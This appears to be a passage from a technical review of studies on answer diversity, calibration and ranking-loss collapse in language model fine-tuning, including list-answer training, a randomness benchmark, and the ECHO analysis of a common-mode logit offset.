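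For diagnoses, asking for a list made almost every answer distinct, and training for lists mainly made more of them correct, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%. For programs, by contrast, accuracy rose from 29% to 49%. The single-answer baseline was weak, though, since even the original Qwen model, with no further training, reached 34% when asked for a list.

Puri and colleagues also tested questions from HotPotQA, a trivia dataset, after removing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. Each question had one correct answer. Reported coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.27, while accuracy stayed at 0.19. The coverage of 0.17 is hard to interpret because it is below the accuracy, and three samples should contain the correct answer at least as often as one of them does.

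Distinct answers within a list are weak evidence of a broader policy, because the reward forbids duplicates. A better test compares 30 separate samples from the single-answer model with ten lists of three from the list model. On 5,000 medical cases, the single-answer model gave about four distinct diagnoses per case and the list model about eight, and more of the list model's diagnoses were correct. If the list model had repeated the same list each time, it would have given only three. But the second and third answers in a list depend on the first, so the count doesn't show whether the model's first answer varies more from sample to sample. Comparing only the first answers with the single-answer model's samples would come closer to measuring how widely the policy spreads its probability over single answers.

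Longer lists contain more correct diagnoses, but a smaller share of their entries is correct. In a separate analysis, the share of correct answers was 78% for lists of two, 68% for three, 65% for four and 62% for five. That is about 1.6 correct diagnoses in a list of two and 3.1 in a list of five. The 68% for lists of three doesn't match the 79% in the main results, and Puri and colleagues don't explain the difference.

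### Calibration with one answer and with several

In a second version of the training, the model writes a confidence beside each answer. The training subtracts a penalty from the reward for correct answers. This penalty is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model gives confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first answer is correct, the penalty is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or 0.087. This kind of penalty is lowest on average when each confidence equals the chance that the answer is correct.

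The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of one answer, which is the first answer in a list.

| Task | One answer, rewarded for correctness | List, rewarded for correctness | One answer, also rewarded for calibration | List, also rewarded for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Trivia with missing paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programs | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

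With a reward for correctness alone, the list model was better calibrated on all three tasks, though barely so on programs. Rewarding calibration directly helped more on diagnoses and trivia, but on trivia it left the list model much worse calibrated than the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the list model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the correct answer, and that training never corrected this. A list can therefore be varied and still overconfident as a whole, because the model leaves no probability for answers outside the list.

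### Asking for a list without training for one

A developer can also ask an existing model for several answers without changing its weights. Puri and colleagues cite *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) as showing that asking a model to enumerate answers, or to produce them one after another, can make its output more diverse. But when Puri and colleagues asked the original Qwen model for three diagnoses, 93% of its answers were distinct and only 31% were correct.

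Asking for a list doesn't change the model's weights, so a more varied list shows that the model could still produce the alternatives, even if it rarely gave them when asked for one answer. Narrow single answers are therefore poor evidence that training has erased the others. The remedy also depends on whether an answer has become rare or been erased, since a new prompt can recover only a rare one.

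Some users need a model's answers to come in realistic proportions as well as to vary. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 448 problems that each define a random process, such as "generate a random sample from a Poisson distribution" or "shuffle this list". The model answers each problem 100 separate times, and its answers are compared with 10,000 draws from the true distribution using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The model fails a problem if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.

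This standard is lenient, since by the usual approximation a set of 100 answers fails only if the gap exceeds about 22 percentage points. A model asked for a random number from 1 to 100 could choose 50 or lower 70% of the time, instead of half the time, and still pass. Yet no model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, and the far smaller Qwen3.5-2B 18%. These figures are for models answering without extended reasoning; using it raised scores somewhat.

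Some models collapsed onto a plausible value, and others spread their answers over the wrong range. Abaskohi and colleagues cite work by West and Potts in which base models produced random numbers better than aligned models did, which suggests that post-training is a cause. Their own comparison can't isolate the part of post-training responsible, because the models differ in size, data and every stage of training.

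### When a ranking loss collapses onto one token

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about the form of the loss. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 prompts about driving decisions, each with four responses ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. They used the listwise Plackett-Luce loss and scored each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy.

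Training succeeded by the usual measures. On 600 new lists, the model gave its highest score to the best response 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the responses it wrote itself degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". The average log-probability of the best responses also fell by 11 per token, so a typical token became nearly 60,000 times less probable.

Li and colleagues trace the collapse to a change in the final hidden state, the vector the network produces at each position in a text. The output layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, W, to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Training changes the hidden state differently at each position, but part of the change is the same everywhere. Li and colleagues call this shared part the common-mode offset, b. It adds the same vector, Wb, to the logits at every position, whatever the prompt or response.

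The offset can grow because the loss depends on differences between scores. When Li and colleagues added only the trained offset to the original model, the average log-probability per token fell by 65.1 for the best responses and 65.2 for the others. The gap between them hardly changed, so the loss had almost no gradient to reverse the shift. The shift test reveals the same weakness, but here it arises inside the network and affects the whole vocabulary.

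Whether the offset does visible damage depends on which tokens it favours. Suppose the original model's preferred token is 20 logits above a rare token at some position. If the offset raises the rare token by 25 logits relative to the preferred one, the rare token ends up 5 logits higher, which makes it about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the offset to the original gap the dose, which here is 25/20, or 1.25. In 510 snapshots from ten collapsing models, no rare token took over most positions until the median dose had passed 1, but a dose above 1 did not always cause a collapse.

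Li and colleagues also added the offset to an untrained copy of the model, which made the same token dominate every response to new prompts. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. When they subtracted half of Wb from the collapsed model's logits during generation, the share of degenerate responses fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The model went back to producing normal text, but it didn't learn the intended answer format.

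The collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models trained with this loss, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Some needed up to six times as much training as Llama-2 before they collapsed. In two of the 14, most responses cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash", rather than repeating a single token.

### Whether longer lists cause the collapse

The same collapse occurred with pairs of responses, so it does not require a listwise loss. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between losses to how large the gap between scores must be before each loss stops widening it.

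For a logistic loss, the push to widen the gap is proportional to σ(−β × gap). It falls to about 1% of its starting value when β × gap reaches 5, which Li and colleagues treat as the stopping point. Training therefore stops at a gap of about 5/β. If the score is an average per token and β is 0.12, that is 42 nats per token, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. Standard DPO instead sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. With β at 0.1 and responses averaging 182 tokens, the gap at the stopping point is only 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token.

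The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained on pairs from UltraFeedback. SimPO averages over tokens, as the first loss does, but uses a larger beta. Training takes probability away from some tokens, and "captured probability" is the share of it that goes to one other token. The results in the last column come from a public reward model that was not used in training.

| Pairwise loss | Training length | Demanded gap per token | Dose | Captured probability | Degenerate responses | Wins against original model |
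|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference policy | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| Standard DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

All five runs used a pairwise loss, yet the results range from total collapse to healthy text. Beta, how the score treats length, and the amount of training matter more in these runs than the number of responses compared. The first setting is extreme for DPO, because for 182-token responses, an average score with beta at 0.12 is roughly equivalent to a summed score with beta at 0.0007. Li and colleagues do say that listwise losses push harder on the offset than pairwise ones, although ordinary fine-tuning already produces an offset.

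Adding a reference policy made little difference, so DPO's protection came from how little it requires of the model. This result doesn't rule out a larger effect from a KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which works differently from a reference policy inside a score.

SimPO's first run failed in another way. Its responses seldom repeated, but they turned into strings of unrelated words, and the reward model scored the original model's answers higher on about nine prompts in ten. The lost probability had spread across thousands of unlikely tokens instead of gathering on one. Measured by entropy alone, this might look like a desirable spread, so a study of spread also has to check whether the alternatives are acceptable.

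Most of these runs began with base models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Li and colleagues ran SimPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B with the SimPO developers' settings, no single token came to dominate the model's output, even with three times the usual training. The longer training still reduced quality. The trained model beat the model it started from on 63% of prompts after the usual amount of training, but on only 34% after three times as much.

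Across 17 UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked new responses more accurately tended to write worse answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. The correlation pools five runs that used lists of four responses with twelve that used pairs, so it doesn't compare the two types. It is a reason not to assume that a model that ranks accurately also writes good answers, whichever loss it was trained with.

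### Imitation compared with a listwise loss

Two runs in the same study come closest to comparing pointwise and listwise training. Both trained Llama-2-7B on the driving data for 1,512 steps, three times the usual length. The first trained the model only to imitate the best response in each list, while the second added the Plackett-Luce loss over all four responses. After imitation alone, no token received more than 8.6% of the released probability. With the listwise loss added, one rare token received 70.6%.

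This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the comparison has several limits. The listwise run trained on three more responses per prompt, all worse than the first, and lowered their probability. The share also doesn't measure the total amount of probability released, which can differ greatly between runs. Li and colleagues measured the share on the text of rejected responses, so it doesn't show how many good answers the model can give.

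Only 2% of the second model's responses visibly degenerated, despite the 70.6%. Li and colleagues found that when imitation delays a collapse, the favoured token can take over at positions after the end of the desired answer, where the imitation loss has no effect. A test of the answer alone would then miss the problem.

Listwise training can avoid the collapse. Li and colleagues kept the listwise loss and the imitation term, but removed the offset from the calculation of the rejected responses' scores and added a penalty on the offset. With these changes, no token received more than 20% of the released probability in any of four base models, and at most 12% of responses degenerated. The models still ordered 94% to 96% of new pairs correctly.

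### What a ranking loss preserves

Listwise training also had a clear benefit on the driving data. Li and colleagues set aside the best response in each new list and checked whether the model ranked the other three correctly. Random guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly.

| Training on the driving data | Pairs of lower-ranked responses in the right order |
|---|---|
| Pairwise | 17% to 27% |
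| Imitation of the best response | 41.5% |
| Lists of three, or all pairs | About 58% |
| Lists of four | 82% to 92% |

Pairwise training in this test compared the best response with one alternative, so it gave the model no information about the order of the rest. Under the Plackett-Luce loss, the second-ranked response loses once, the third twice and the fourth three times. Responses that lost more often fell further in probability, which produced the correct order.

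The advantage did not appear on UltraFeedback, where pairwise training slightly improved the order of the lower-ranked responses. Li and colleagues say the benefit depends on the domain. This is probably because driving outcomes have a consistent scale of severity, while one rejected UltraFeedback answer may be worse than another for many different reasons, but they don't test this explanation.

Li and colleagues also found no link between preserving the order of responses and avoiding collapse. A model can rank the second-best response above the third and still write only "textt". On the driving data, listwise training preserved information about the alternatives, as its defenders claim, but did not keep them likely.

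### Entropy weight and sampling temperature

The method in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, which gives entropy its own weight, α, changes neither the number of responses nor the way the loss compares them. Its effect has a simple interpretation. If one takes the standard RLHF optimum, raises every response's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, the result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(x, y)/(βT))

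When α = βT, this is exactly the method's optimum. Training with the separate entropy weight therefore has the same target as sampling whole responses from the standard optimum at temperature T. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, T is 10.

The usual temperature setting can't produce this result, because it changes the probabilities for one token at a time. Suppose a policy writes answer A 60% of the time and four other answers 10% of the time each, and those four start with the same word, which differs from A's first word. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers lowers A's share to 38%. Applying it to the first word lowers A's share only to 55%, because the calculation treats the four alternatives as a single option.

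Sampling temperature also affects comparisons of how varied two models' answers are. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% becomes 77% and 23% at a temperature of 0.7. Puri and colleagues used 0.7 to generate responses during training. Li and colleagues used it to generate the answers that the reward models judged, and also left out the least likely tokens. Abaskohi and colleagues used 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A study of pointwise and listwise losses would need to sample every model at the same temperature, since a lower temperature makes any model look more confident without changing what it has learned.
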